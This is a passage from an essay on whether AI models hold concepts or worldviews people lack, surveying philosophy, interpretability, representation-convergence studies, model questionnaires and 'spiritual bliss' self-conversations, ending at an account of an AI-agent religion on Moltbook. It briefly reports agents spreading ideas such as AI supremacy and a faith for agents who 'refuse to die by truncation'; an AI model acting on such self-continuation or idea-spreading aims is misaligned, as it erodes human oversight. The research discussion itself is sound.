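Nagel was arguing against Davidson, who had denied that people can make sense of a language that is largely true but untranslatable. Nagel took this to imply that people like us could conceive of anything that exists. He considered that a form of idealism, the view that the world depends on minds. People whose minds never developed past the age of nine, if they reasoned as Davidson did, would wrongly conclude that they could put every truth into words. By "us" Nagel meant people whose mental powers are not dramatically greater or smaller than his own, so upgrading human brains, as the narrator of Chiang's story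 hopes to do, would not refute him.

Edward thinks Nagel mostly explained why his own view is intuitive and never discussed Davidson's actual reason, which came from Tarski's work on truth. Edward also argues, using a chess example, that Davidson could accept truths beyond human understanding. A player resigns, and a child who knows the rules asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow. In a shorter version, *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward adds that the child can follow the reasoning for a checkmate in two moves, but the reasoning for four is too long.

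The child has every concept in the explanation, such as king, move and check. So a person can be unable to grasp a truth that their language can express. Davidson denied only that there could be truths our language cannot express.

Edward's reply seems to answer the charge against Davidson, and it raises the question of whether the nine-year-olds lack concepts or are like the child at the chessboard. Mathematicians define the central ideas of calculus in terms of ordinary numbers and phrases such as "for every" and "there is". Someone who can't learn calculus may understand all of these but be unable to keep the definitions in mind. So some people who seem to lack a concept may instead be unable to keep track of a long combination of concepts they already have.

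### Can people explain anything that can be explained?

The physicist David Deutsch holds that human explanation is universal. In Chomsky's account of the argument, people learned during the Enlightenment to look for ever better explanations, and their progress has been unbounded since. Chomsky replies that "infinite" does not mean "limitless". For example, the infinite set of English sentences includes no Greek ones.

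That is a good reply to anyone who argues that people can explain everything because they can go on explaining forever. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, suggest a comparison that better supports the universal view. An adding machine can only add, while a universal computer, given the right program and enough time and memory, can compute anything that any other computer can. Other animals might be like adding machines and people like universal computers. A superior mind would then be faster than ours and remember more, but people with enough time and paper could eventually reach any conclusion it reached. The rat's failure in the maze would then be very weak evidence that human understanding has similar limits.

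However, computing an answer is different from understanding it. A patient clerk could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand and announce excellent moves without knowing why they were good, or even that they were chess moves. Similarly, people could in principle work through a program that reproduced a superior mind and still lack its concepts. Mathematicians have proved that universal computers exist, but nobody has proved anything comparable about explanation, and Boudry and colleagues offer the comparison between computation and explanation only as a possibility.

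Their main argument is that tools extend what people can understand. McGinn once compared people's mental limits to their inability to fly, and Vlerick replied that people fly in aeroplanes. Vlerick also says that judging what people can know from their unaided brains is like judging what a crane can lift from the strength of its operator. Writing lets people store far more than they can remember, mathematics lets them reason about things they cannot picture, and instruments let them detect ultraviolet light and X-rays. People can also divide the work. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does.

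Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reported that humans would never understand curved space-time, because human brains had evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds. The report would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since. If science does have a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to feel like a swamp, where each advance takes more effort than the last, and they think a sudden wall is unlikely.

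Boudry and colleagues are right that nobody can infer the limits of science from the limits of the unaided brain. But history is a biased sample, because it records only the questions that people managed to ask. The anthropologists might have correctly listed ten other subjects that people would never understand, and nobody today would know what those subjects were. Boudry and colleagues also want pessimists to show that no possible combination of tools would ever help with a given mystery. That is a fair demand of McGinn, who names consciousness as an example and so needs to know a good deal about it to show that nobody can understand it. It is less fair to someone who says only that some truths are probably beyond human understanding, without claiming to know which.

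McGinn tried to identify the obstacle. He conjectured that people understand things by dividing them into simple elements and finding the laws by which they combine, and that experience is not made of brain cells in that way. Vlerick answers that sciences based on statistics, such as epidemiology, don't seem to explain things that way.

### What counts as grasping something?

Part of the disagreement is about the word "grasp". Vlerick and Boudry distinguish having a true theory from having an intuitive feel for it. Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can calculate how many edges and faces it has, but it is doubtful that any can picture one. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions that people find very hard to make sense of. Vlerick and Boudry argue that people's bewilderment about consciousness does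 not support McGinn's conclusion that the true theory of it is out of reach.

Chomsky tells a similar story about gravity but draws the opposite lesson. Scientists before Newton wanted to understand the world as a machine whose parts push on each other. In Newton's theory, the planets pull on each other across empty space, an idea Newton himself called absurd. According to Chomsky, scientists never came to find this conceivable, and instead lowered their aim from understanding the world to understanding theories about it.

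Both sides accept that people have an excellent theory of gravity and that it once seemed absurd. If grasping something means having a true theory and being able to use it, people can grasp far more than their ancestors needed to. But they may have reached a limit with Newton if grasping something means finding it as intuitive as the motion of a cart pushed by hand. That limit can shift a little. Boudry and colleagues note that experienced physicists often sense that a result in quantum mechanics is wrong before they can say why.

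### A billion easy steps

The child at the chessboard had all the concepts but could not keep track of them. Being unable to form a concept at all is a different problem, with a different remedy. In the journal Inference, Chomsky separates what people know about arithmetic from what they can do with it in their heads, where memory limits them. Almost nobody can multiply two twenty-digit numbers mentally, but most people who went to school could do it on paper.

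Some truths are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. The exact product of two numbers with ten billion digits each has about twenty billion digits. Someone reading five digits a second for sixteen hours a day would need around 190 years to read them all.

A proof can also be too long for a person to read. Suppose it has a billion steps, each as easy as "this number is even, so adding two gives another even number", and a reader needs ten seconds for each. Someone reading eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need nearly 1,400 years to finish.

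About 1,400 people could read the whole proof in a year. If they misjudged one step in ten thousand, they would make about 100,000 mistakes, so three people should read each step. As long as their mistakes were independent, all three would misjudge a given step only once in a trillion times, and the chance that all three missed an error anywhere in the proof would be at most about one in a thousand. The readers would then have excellent grounds for accepting the theorem, though perhaps none of them could say why it was true.

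An outline might help a reader follow a proof of a billion steps. Suppose every thousand steps prove one small result, every thousand small results prove a larger one, and a thousand larger results prove the theorem. A reader could go through the thousand larger results in under three hours. Checking the small results behind one of them, and the steps behind one of those, would bring the total to a little over eight hours. But this works only if somebody can state the intermediate results briefly. If the proof consists of a billion unrelated cases, the outline can contain only the fact that somebody checked them all.

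If one step depended on a concept that no human could form, all the readers would get stuck there, and hiring more of them would not help. They might still defer to the machine, as Vlerick's colour-blind man counts as red whatever his wife says is red, but they could not check the step. But getting stuck would not prove that the concept was beyond human capacity. The readers might only need teaching, just as chess grandmasters learned unfamiliar ideas from a program.

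The arguments for human limits support the claim that some truths are too long or intricate for people to follow much better than the claim that some are ungraspable. Edward's chess example is purely about length, and the rat's failure could be partly about losing count. Fodor and Nagel make it reasonable to suspect that there are concepts people can't form, but neither identifies one. The argument about tools is most convincing about length, because paper, computers and colleagues directly make up for limited memory and time.

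With AI, the more immediate difficulty is the length of its arguments. A machine can write more steps than anyone could read, even if each step is easy and uses only familiar concepts. People can divide up the reading, ask for an outline, or have a program check the steps. Concepts that humans cannot grasp would be rarer, if they exist, but more serious, because people might not understand the machine's conclusion, let alone the reasoning behind it.

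A machine with such concepts would not have to be superior in every way. On Fodor's argument its mind is bounded too, and its limits may differ from those of a human mind because it is built differently from a brain. People and machines might have overlapping ranges, with each able to form some concepts that the other cannot, rather than standing on different levels as Lem's GOLEM supposes. How much the ranges overlap presumably depends on what the machine learned from, and large language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote.

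## Does training on human writing give a model human concepts?

People can write only with the concepts they have, so learning those concepts helps a model predict their writing. For example, a model can better predict the next entry in a ship's log if it keeps track of the wind, as the captain did. But training rewards correct predictions however the model arrives at them, so it does not require the model to learn every human concept, or only human concepts.

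Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use sets to compare the concepts a machine understands (C_M) with those its human interpreter understands (C_H). C_M \ C_H contains the machine's concepts that the interpreter lacks. People might learn some of these from a good explanation. Those that nobody can translate into human terms are the alien concepts, C_A.

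Suppose a model has the concepts *dog*, *river*, *irony*, K and L, and its interpreter has *dog*, *river*, *irony* and *the smell of rain*. K applies to words whose third letter is the same as their last. People have little use for K, but anyone can learn it from that definition. Every attempt to explain L fails. Then C_M \ C_H is {K, L} and C_A is {L}. *The smell of rain* is in neither set, because it is a human concept that the model lacks.

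Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that AI systems built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. The strong form of the conjecture is that people could understand everything important about how such a system behaves, and the weak form is that they could understand most of it. People may take as long as they need and use notes and tools, but the explanation has to be short compared with the network. Without that condition the conjecture would be trivial, because a printout of all the arithmetic behind an answer would count as an explanation, even though it would help no more than the numbers Lucie's bank showed her.

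Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the conjecture is true. They point out that interpretability research could hardly succeed if even the weak form were false, but this shows only that the research depends on it. Evidence for the conjecture has to come from comparing models with people.

### Guessing a word from its definition

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined models trained only to predict text, with no post-training, in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). They gave each model example descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description to complete. For instance, the model should follow "Earth's natural satellite" with "moon". On a large collection of everyday objects, the open-weight model LLaMA3-70B produced the exact word about 80 per cent of the time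 after one example and 89 per cent after 24.

The researchers also tried to mislead the model with an example that paired the description it would have to complete with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples about other objects, it increasingly ignored the label and gave the real word, so it was doing more than copying.

They then used the model's activations to work out which objects it treated as similar, and compared the results with human judgements. On a standard set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older kind of word vector. When people picked the odd one out of three pictured objects, the activations predicted their choice 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and disagreement among people limits any prediction to about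 68 per cent. Using the activations, they could also sort 91 per cent of objects into the categories that people had given them, such as animals or food. The activations also helped predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects, although the model had learned from text alone.

The match was worst where people's judgements depended on colour or texture. The overlap is still large for a system that has never seen anything. However, people wrote the descriptions, chose the objects and supplied the correct words, so a model with a thousand additional concepts of its own could have scored just as well. Ningyu Xu and colleagues also caution that models may not use these representations when they write ordinary text.

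### What a text predictor misses about flowers

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the senses in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini.

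People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers compared each model's agreement with people to the agreement between one person and another. They compared four models on seven scales that do not directly involve the senses or movement. In 16 of these 28 comparisons, they found no evidence that the model agreed with a person less than another person would. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

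GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on scales closely connected with vision, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. The strength of that connection explained about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's advantage, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. Training on images is a plausible cause, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and their developers disclosed little about the training. All four models date from 2022 and 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

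A model that misjudges how much people experience flowers by smell lacks something that people have. Like the smell of rain in the example above, what it lacks belongs to C_H and not to C_M. These results therefore do not support the conclusion, sometimes drawn from them, that models think in a foreign way. Neither study shows a model using a concept that people do not have, though neither was designed to find one.

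### Do capable models come to agree?

If human concepts mostly reflect the way the world is, a machine might arrive at them without copying people. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if some learn from pictures and others from text (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). The name comes from Plato, who compared the things people see to shadows of a more real world. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same reality, and capable networks recover that reality from either one.

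Researchers can test this by comparing neighbours. They show a vision model a picture of a canoe and give a language model its caption. They then find the ten other pictures that the vision model places closest to the canoe, and the ten other captions that the language model places closest to the caption. If three of the ten match, the canoe's score is 0.3. The score for the two models is the average over all the pictures. With 1,024 captioned pictures, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance. Other measures compare the similarities among all the pictures at once.

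Gröger and colleagues found that scores on these global measures can rise for reasons unrelated to how similar two networks are. Networks that use more numbers to represent each item tend to score higher even on unrelated data. Researchers also usually report the best match between any pair of layers, and networks with more layers have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only the amount by which the real score exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores.

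They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, a standard global measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, while the correlation for a measure of shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that capable models increasingly agree about which things are near each other, but found little evidence of agreement about how everything is arranged overall. They named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

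In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) questioned this distinction because the neighbour test ignores exact distances, whereas the global measures depend on them. For a fairer comparison, they connected all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then checked whether two models made the same connections. Agreement on this global test also survived the correction and generally grew with model size, but it weakened when the lengths of the connections had to match too.

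Shi, Han and colleagues replied a month later in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that about 88 per cent of the connections the models shared in this test joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeated the local one. They also doubted the correction, which turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling trend of −0.85 for one family of language models. They could predict this drop by looking at the models separately. They consider global agreement an open question.

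Agreement about neighbours is better supported, though it depends on how many pictures are in the test. With more pictures, the ten nearest to a canoe are closer to it and harder to tell apart. Some of the vision models were trained on pictures without captions or labels, so they could not have learned what resembles a canoe from human writing. Much of the agreement between models presumably comes from the world, or at least from the parts of it that people photograph. But models that agree with each other do not necessarily agree with people. Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could converge on a distinction for which people have no concept.

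### Temperature, electrons and other real things

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis, which gives a reason to expect people and machines to converge on similar concepts. It says that for most physical systems, a short summary carries nearly all the information about the system that matters elsewhere. A bath, for example, contains an astronomical number of water molecules, but someone about to get in needs to know little more than how hot and how deep it is. According to the hypothesis, many kinds of mind would learn roughly the same summaries, which include everyday human concepts.

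The hypothesis is persuasive for temperature and trees. It is less clearly right for irony or mortgages, which depend on human society, though human writing contains plenty of evidence about them. The larger difficulty is that which details matter depends on the purpose. A chemist checking the bath for contamination needs a different summary from the bather. Predicting text requires information that neither of them needs, such as how often writers of instruction manuals put a comma after "then". The hypothesis gives a good reason to expect many shared concepts, but a model could also have others that are useful only for the model's task.

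Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle if a theory kept making correct predictions about new cases while being nowhere near the truth. They argue that a network that does well on new cases likewise probably has internal representations that correspond to real things. That seems right, but it does not make the representations human concepts. Electrons existed long before anybody had a concept of them, and a model might be the first to pick out something else that is real.

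### Counting possible concepts

Pierucci and colleagues try to show how much room there is for concepts that people lack. They count the possible properties of a network's internal states and compare the total with the number of possible descriptions. The argument runs as follows:

1. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether it consists of words, formulas or computer code.
2. Anyone could arrange all such strings in a single list, with the shortest first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order. The descriptions are therefore countable, which means that each can have its own whole number.
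3. A property is a set of internal states. "The refusal feature is strongly active", for example, picks out the states in which that is so.
4. If a network has infinitely many possible states, no numbered list can contain all its properties.
5. So some properties have no finite description.

The fourth step relies on a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor, which implies that no list of properties can be complete. For any such list, and any series of different states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, there is a property that includes state 1 exactly when the first property on the list leaves it out, state 2 exactly when the second leaves it out, and likewise down the list. This property differs from the first over state 1, from the second over state 2, and from every other property on the list over some state, so it is not on the list.

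A real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states, N. Each property either includes or excludes each state, which gives 2 to the power N properties. For example, a network of two units that can each be on or off has four states: both off, only the first on, only the second on, and both on. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16, properties. "The first unit is on" includes two states, "at least one unit is on" includes three, and one property includes none. People can easily describe all 16.

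A network with three units has 8 states and 256 properties, and one with four has 16 states and 65,536 properties. A network with fifty units is still small, but it has about 1.1 quadrillion states. For most of its properties, no description would be much shorter than a list with a yes or no for every state, which would take up about 140 terabytes. Every property of a finite network has a description in principle, but even at fifty units almost none has one short enough for a person to read.

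Pierucci and colleagues say that this does not show that any trained model uses such a property. Most of the sets are arbitrary collections of states. An internal structure must reliably track something and affect what the model does next to count as a representation in their sense. Only experiments on trained models can show whether one has a representation that people cannot interpret.

The count may be even less informative than that. A network can respond to a property only if some part of it can detect the property, and that part's weights are a finite list of numbers that specify exactly what it detects. So no real network could use a property that has no finite description. Nor could a network with a few billion weights detect a typical property of the fifty-unit network, because storing the yes-or-no list would take far more information than its weights contain. The properties that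 models do use all have descriptions no longer than the models themselves. A list of several billion numbers doesn't help a human reader, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a short explanation. But counting properties cannot show that short explanations are missing, so that remains to be shown in some other way.

The same count applies to human brains. Even if each of a brain's roughly 86 billion neurons were a simple switch, the brain would have 2 to the power 86 billion states, and 2 to the power of that number of properties. Almost none of these properties would have a readable description. If the argument showed that language models were alien, it would show the same about people, yet nobody concludes that people think mostly in concepts they could never explain to each other.

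### What prediction might add

A better argument that some of a model's concepts may not be human comes from how networks process text. To predict the next word, a network builds intermediate structures, and training keeps those that improve the prediction. Training on human writing favours human categories in the text the network reads and the words it predicts, but Pierucci and colleagues argue that it doesn't guarantee that the intermediate structures will match those categories.

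The clearest precedents for machine concepts that people lack come from machines with unfamiliar senses. An electronic nose records how an array of gas sensors responds over time. A network that learns to recognise smells from these recordings may sort them by patterns that people cannot smell and have no words for. This makes it plausible that a machine trained on unfamiliar kinds of data would draw distinctions that people don't, but it is weaker evidence about a model trained on novels, emails and textbooks.

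In one imagined case, a single feature inside a language model responds to a deceptive promise, music that seems about to end but continues, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person would probably say these all upset an expectation. But the feature might represent something more exact, for which "upset expectation" is only a rough translation.

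If language models have alien concepts, many of those concepts may be like this. People would have a workable description that failed in some cases, and they might improve it by studying the failures. Such a concept would fall between K, which anyone can learn in a moment, and L, which nobody can learn. The sets C_H and C_A make the difference look sharper than it would be in practice.

### Looking for what people can name

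Interpretability researchers have mostly found familiar things inside models, such as sentiment, truthfulness, places, dates and refusal. This might suggest that models' concepts largely overlap with ours. Pierucci and colleagues compare the pattern to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe. They ask why everything in networks looks so human when networks could represent information in a vast number of ways.

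They suspect that the methods are partly responsible, since so many start with a category that people supply. To look for sentiment, for example, researchers train a small program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether people labelled a sentence positive or negative. Such a probe won't reveal concepts that the researchers didn't look for.

Some methods do not need labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without being told which features to look for, to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses one assumes that the model's concepts are directions in the activations and that few are active at a time. Concepts are not always directions, however. Pierucci and colleagues cite research that found models representing the days of the week in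 a circle. Researchers also tend to judge features by whether people can give them a sensible label, so a feature that nobody can name is likely to look like a failure of the method.

The studies of overlap have the same limitation. Ningyu Xu and colleagues began with human definitions, and the other team used scales that people had designed for rating words. The tests of the Platonic hypothesis used pictures that people had captioned. Because they all started from human material, these studies can show that a model has human concepts, but not what share of its concepts those make up.

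This bias removes a reason to believe that alien concepts are absent, but it is not evidence that they are present. It would be more useful to measure how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain with the features they can name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest stating the weak form of their conjecture in roughly those terms. Even then, the unexplained part could be noise or ordinary concepts that nobody had yet found. Pierucci and colleagues would instead start by looking for whatever is stable and affects behaviour, and only then ask what it means.

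### Training by reward

The argument for overlap depends heavily on the training text, and post-training can increase or reduce that overlap. When people rate a model's answers, their categories shape the model again. But developers also reward models for outcomes a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. That reward is the same whether the model thinks in terms of loops and variables or in terms no programmer would recognise.

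Pierucci and colleagues cite two experiments with communicating agents. In the first, Lee, Cho and Kiela took agents trained to communicate in human language and rewarded them for succeeding at a task. Unless the researchers added constraints, the agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language while remaining useful to the agents. In the second, by Kottur and colleagues, agents developed codes that worked almost perfectly but made little sense to people.

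A strange code can still express ordinary concepts, as a child's secret alphabet does. But Ohmer and colleagues, whose work Pierucci and colleagues also describe, found that when a code divided objects by certain attributes, the agents came to represent those attributes more strongly. Agents that communicated with each other also became more alike internally. So reward can change what agents distinguish as well as how they talk. However, these were small systems playing simple games, and people had chosen the attributes.

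A large language model starts reward training with a great many human concepts, and the training doesn't favor discarding those that help. The model will therefore probably add to and adjust its concepts before any wholesale replacement. Additions should be most common where reward training makes up a large part of the total and the problem has useful patterns that people have not noticed. A program that learns a game entirely by playing against itself is the extreme case, since it has no human text to start from.

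The study of definitions does not show whether this happens in language models, because it used only models that had not had reward training. Researchers could repeat it on the same model before and after such training. If the match with human judgements got worse, the model would have lost or altered some human concepts. The model might also gain concepts that people lack without any change in the match.

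## Do today's models hold worldviews or religions of their own?

A model with only human concepts could still combine them into beliefs that few people hold. The most direct way to find out whether models do this is to ask them. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave two psychological questionnaires to eight models from six companies, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

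### A bleaker world

The first questionnaire measures general beliefs about what the world is like. Respondents rate eighteen statements, such as "Most things in life are kind of boring", on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their answers give scores from 0 to 5 for how safe, enticing and alive they think the world is, and an overall score for how good they think it is. "Alive" means roughly that the world has purposes and that events happen for a reason. The researchers gave a model each statement separately, so that earlier answers could not affect later ones, and repeated the questionnaire ten times. They compared the scores with those of 5,171 adults.

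On average, the models scored lower than people on all four scales, with the largest gap on "alive" and the smallest on "enticing". Claude Opus 5, however, came close to the human average on every scale except "alive". The models also differed from one another less than people do.

A low score for "alive" is understandable, because the scale includes the statement "What happens in the world is meant to happen", and many people with a scientific outlook would disagree with that. The human volunteers varied more on this scale than on any other. They had chosen to take part and were mostly English speakers in the United States, so the gap might be different in another group.

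The second questionnaire has 42 questions about subjects such as human nature, morality and the purpose of life, with 119 possible answers in all. For 53 of these answers, a little under half, either all eight models chose the answer every time or none ever did. If a question offers three answers and every model always picks the first, that counts as agreement on all three.

Every model's answers described people as equal and interdependent, the political order as unjust, life as worth living, and the highest state of consciousness as going beyond the ego. The answers differed most on questions such as whether morality has a source beyond the human world and whether tradition is a source of knowledge. Only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, gave answers that favoured collectivism. Nobody has collected human answers for comparison, so it is impossible to say how unusual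 the models' answers are.

None of these views is foreign to human thought. But the questionnaires, like the tests of shared concepts, could not have revealed a foreign view, because they offered only answers that people had devised.

### Did post-training make the models gloomy?

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the first questionnaire to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model scored within the human range for "good", "safe" and "alive", and just below it for "enticing". Afterwards, its first three scores were significantly lower and close to those of the eight other models, but its score for "enticing" had not changed significantly. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in people's requests may come to represent the world as less safe. They compared only one such pair of models, so they cannot tell which part of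 post-training lowered the scores or whether it would lower them in other models.

Another possible explanation is that the scores changed because a different character is answering. A model trained only to predict text continues a questionnaire much as a person filling it in might, so its answers resemble human ones. After post-training, it answers as an assistant, a character that has had no life in which events could help or bore it. The two explanations could both be true, since safety training helps to form that character.

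### What do the answers prove?

A belief in the functional sense has to help explain and predict what a model does. Someone who believes the world is dangerous will say so on a questionnaire, and will also lock the door at night and advise a friend against hitchhiking. If a model's questionnaire answers do not predict its advice or plans, they are poor evidence of what it believes.

The answers do at least reflect something stable. When the researchers reworded all eighteen statements, the models' scores hardly changed. On the longer questionnaire, two attempts by the same model differed on 13 per cent of questions on average, compared with 22 per cent for attempts by two different models. But a model could have a consistent way of answering questionnaires that has little effect on anything else it does.

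Some answers also changed when the researchers assigned the models a role with a one-sentence instruction, such as "You are a philosopher" or "You are a tax accountant". The roles hardly affected scores on the first questionnaire but changed many answers on the second. As philosophers, the models leaned more towards the view that reality is spiritual, and as tax accountants they leaned more towards hierarchical authority. People do not normally revise their view of ultimate reality when they change jobs, so the second questionnaire probably measures the assigned role as well as the model.

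The researchers looked for a link with behaviour by checking how often the models responded safely to dangerous requests. Across the instructions, models that moved towards the view that moral standards are relative also tended to respond more safely, with a correlation of 0.66. But this was the strongest of 39 such correlations, and the strongest of that many will often be sizeable by chance. The same models also tended to refuse harmless requests more often, so they may just have become more likely to refuse in general.

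Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose looking in a model's activations for the beliefs it states, then altering those activations to see whether its behaviour changes. If strengthening the representation of "the world is dangerous" made a model recommend sturdier locks, that would be much better evidence than another questionnaire that the belief guides what the model does.

### Two copies of a model in conversation

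Questionnaires restrict a model to prewritten answers, but researchers have also let models talk without a set topic. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's abilities and risks. It reported that copies of Claude talking to each other drifted towards profuse gratitude and then increasingly abstract spiritual language. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

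Lopez-Sola and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven models. Each model exchanged 60 messages with a copy of itself, starting with "Hello!". The instructions told both copies that they were AI agents talking to another AI agent and could explore any topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the bliss state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Models from other companies therefore reach the state too, and not all of Anthropic's models do.

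The two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended by describing their own gratitude and peaceful silence. The copies of Gemini sent each other the single word "Presence", and the copies of Qwen repeated "Forever in the quiet". Some of the conversations that didn't end in bliss were just as odd. Two copies of Grok followed an imaginary lawsuit through increasingly obscure hearings and appeals. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano wrote a myth about a "First Weaver" and then began offering each other help with the layout of a PDF.

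Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sorted the finished conversations into six phases, the last two of which counted as bliss. The final phase consists of short, repetitive phrases, which can also appear when two speakers keep saying goodbye. The researchers tried to exclude such cases by checking that a conversation had passed through the later phases before it became repetitive. Even so, distinguishing bliss from a long goodbye is partly a matter of judgement.

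After the conversations, the researchers gave six of the models the questionnaires again, with the dialogue still in their input. Their average scores rose on all four scales of the first questionnaire, moving closer to people's scores. On the second, they were more inclined to say that nature is conscious and that truth is relative. The seventh model, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused to answer any of the 42 questions after its dialogue, although it had answered them all without the dialogue. A basic assumption should stay fixed while other beliefs change, so views that shift this much after sixty messages are poor candidates for basic assumptions.

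### Why do the conversations turn spiritual?

The results for DeepSeek V4 Flash count against taking the transcripts at face value, as showing that the models, left to themselves, turned to what mattered to them. All five of its conversations with the standard instructions and the opening message "Hello!" ended in bliss. None did in the three that had the same instructions but opened with an arithmetic problem. If the model had a strong inclination to contemplate, it would probably have done so at some point after the arithmetic.

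Feedback better explains why the conversations settle at all. Each message becomes part of the input for the next, and both speakers have the same tendencies. If a model tends to praise the last remark and make it sound slightly more profound, its copy will do the same with the reply, much as a microphone next to its own loudspeaker turns a small noise into a howl. The same process could have kept Grok in its lawsuit. Lopez-Sola and colleagues favour this general kind of explanation because models reached the bliss state from different starting points.

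But feedback alone does not explain why models from four companies ended up with silence and unity rather than some other subject. The instructions probably contributed, since telling two AI agents that they are free to explore anything encourages them to discuss their own nature. Post-training also rewards warmth and agreement, and two speakers who agree about everything soon run out of facts to discuss. The models can then follow the many examples of human mystical writing in their training data.

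Models seem to adopt a mystical style in certain situations. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that AI agents pass on to one another in *Mind Viruses*. When they asked models to write messages that would spread an idea, the messages often mentioned consciousness, resonance and echoes, whether the idea was whale protection or AI supremacy. In two open-weight models, the activation direction for this style was close to the directions for characters such as an oracle. The researchers note that conversations in the bliss state use similar language, but they do not know why models associate this language with spreading ideas.

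Nobody has properly tested these explanations against each other. One test would be to train a model without religious and New Age writing and let it talk to a copy of itself. If feedback and agreeableness were enough, the conversation should still settle on a subject, but a different one.

### Where the words come from

In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) traced the origins of such language in detail. Murray Shanahan held two long conversations with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, one mainly about consciousness and the other about the end of the world and similar themes. Beth Singler, who has done fieldwork among New Age believers and new religious movements, then helped him analyse the model's responses.

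Shanahan and Singler found references in the model's output to the burning bush from Judaism, the goddess Kali from Hinduism, the Demiurge from Gnosticism and the Alpha and Omega from Christianity. The model quoted a Buddhist mantra and a chant by the occultist Aleister Crowley, both slightly wrong. It also borrowed from *Alice in Wonderland* and the film *The Matrix*. They compared the mixture to what a person who is "spiritual but not religious" might produce, and noticed that specifically Islamic terms were missing.

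The model combined these borrowings with computing terms, as when it called itself a "bodhisattva of the digital aeon" (a bodhisattva is a Buddhist figure who helps others towards enlightenment). Even "mindfire", which sounds like a word a machine might invent for itself, came from Shanahan's opening prompt. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written in 1998 of a "Mind Fire" spreading across the universe. Applying religious words to computers can produce unfamiliar sentences, but people had been doing it for decades.

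Shanahan also strongly influenced what the model said. It took on the identity of Maitreya, the future Buddha, after he asked it to, and it whispered only after he did. He repeatedly urged it to go further. In the later experiments with two copies of a model, nobody intervened after the first message, so his influence cannot explain why those conversations became spiritual. The analysis is more useful for explaining their vocabulary, since those models had also learned from human writing.

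### The Church of Molt

A more elaborate case soon followed on Moltbook, a Reddit-like internet forum that opened on 28 January 2026 and allowed only AI agents to post. These agents were language models connected to tools that let them carry out tasks. Their owners ran them with OpenClaw, a program that prompted each agent at intervals to read the forum and decide whether to post. A file named SOUL.md described the agent's personality.

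The day after the launch, an agent announced that the Church of Molt was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. Hyde (2026) describes the religion, Crustafarianism, in *Prophet bots*. An agent named RenBot presented it as a faith "for agents who refuse to die by truncation". Truncation is a real problem for a language model because its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. Text that no longer fits is lost unless the agent has saved it somewhere.

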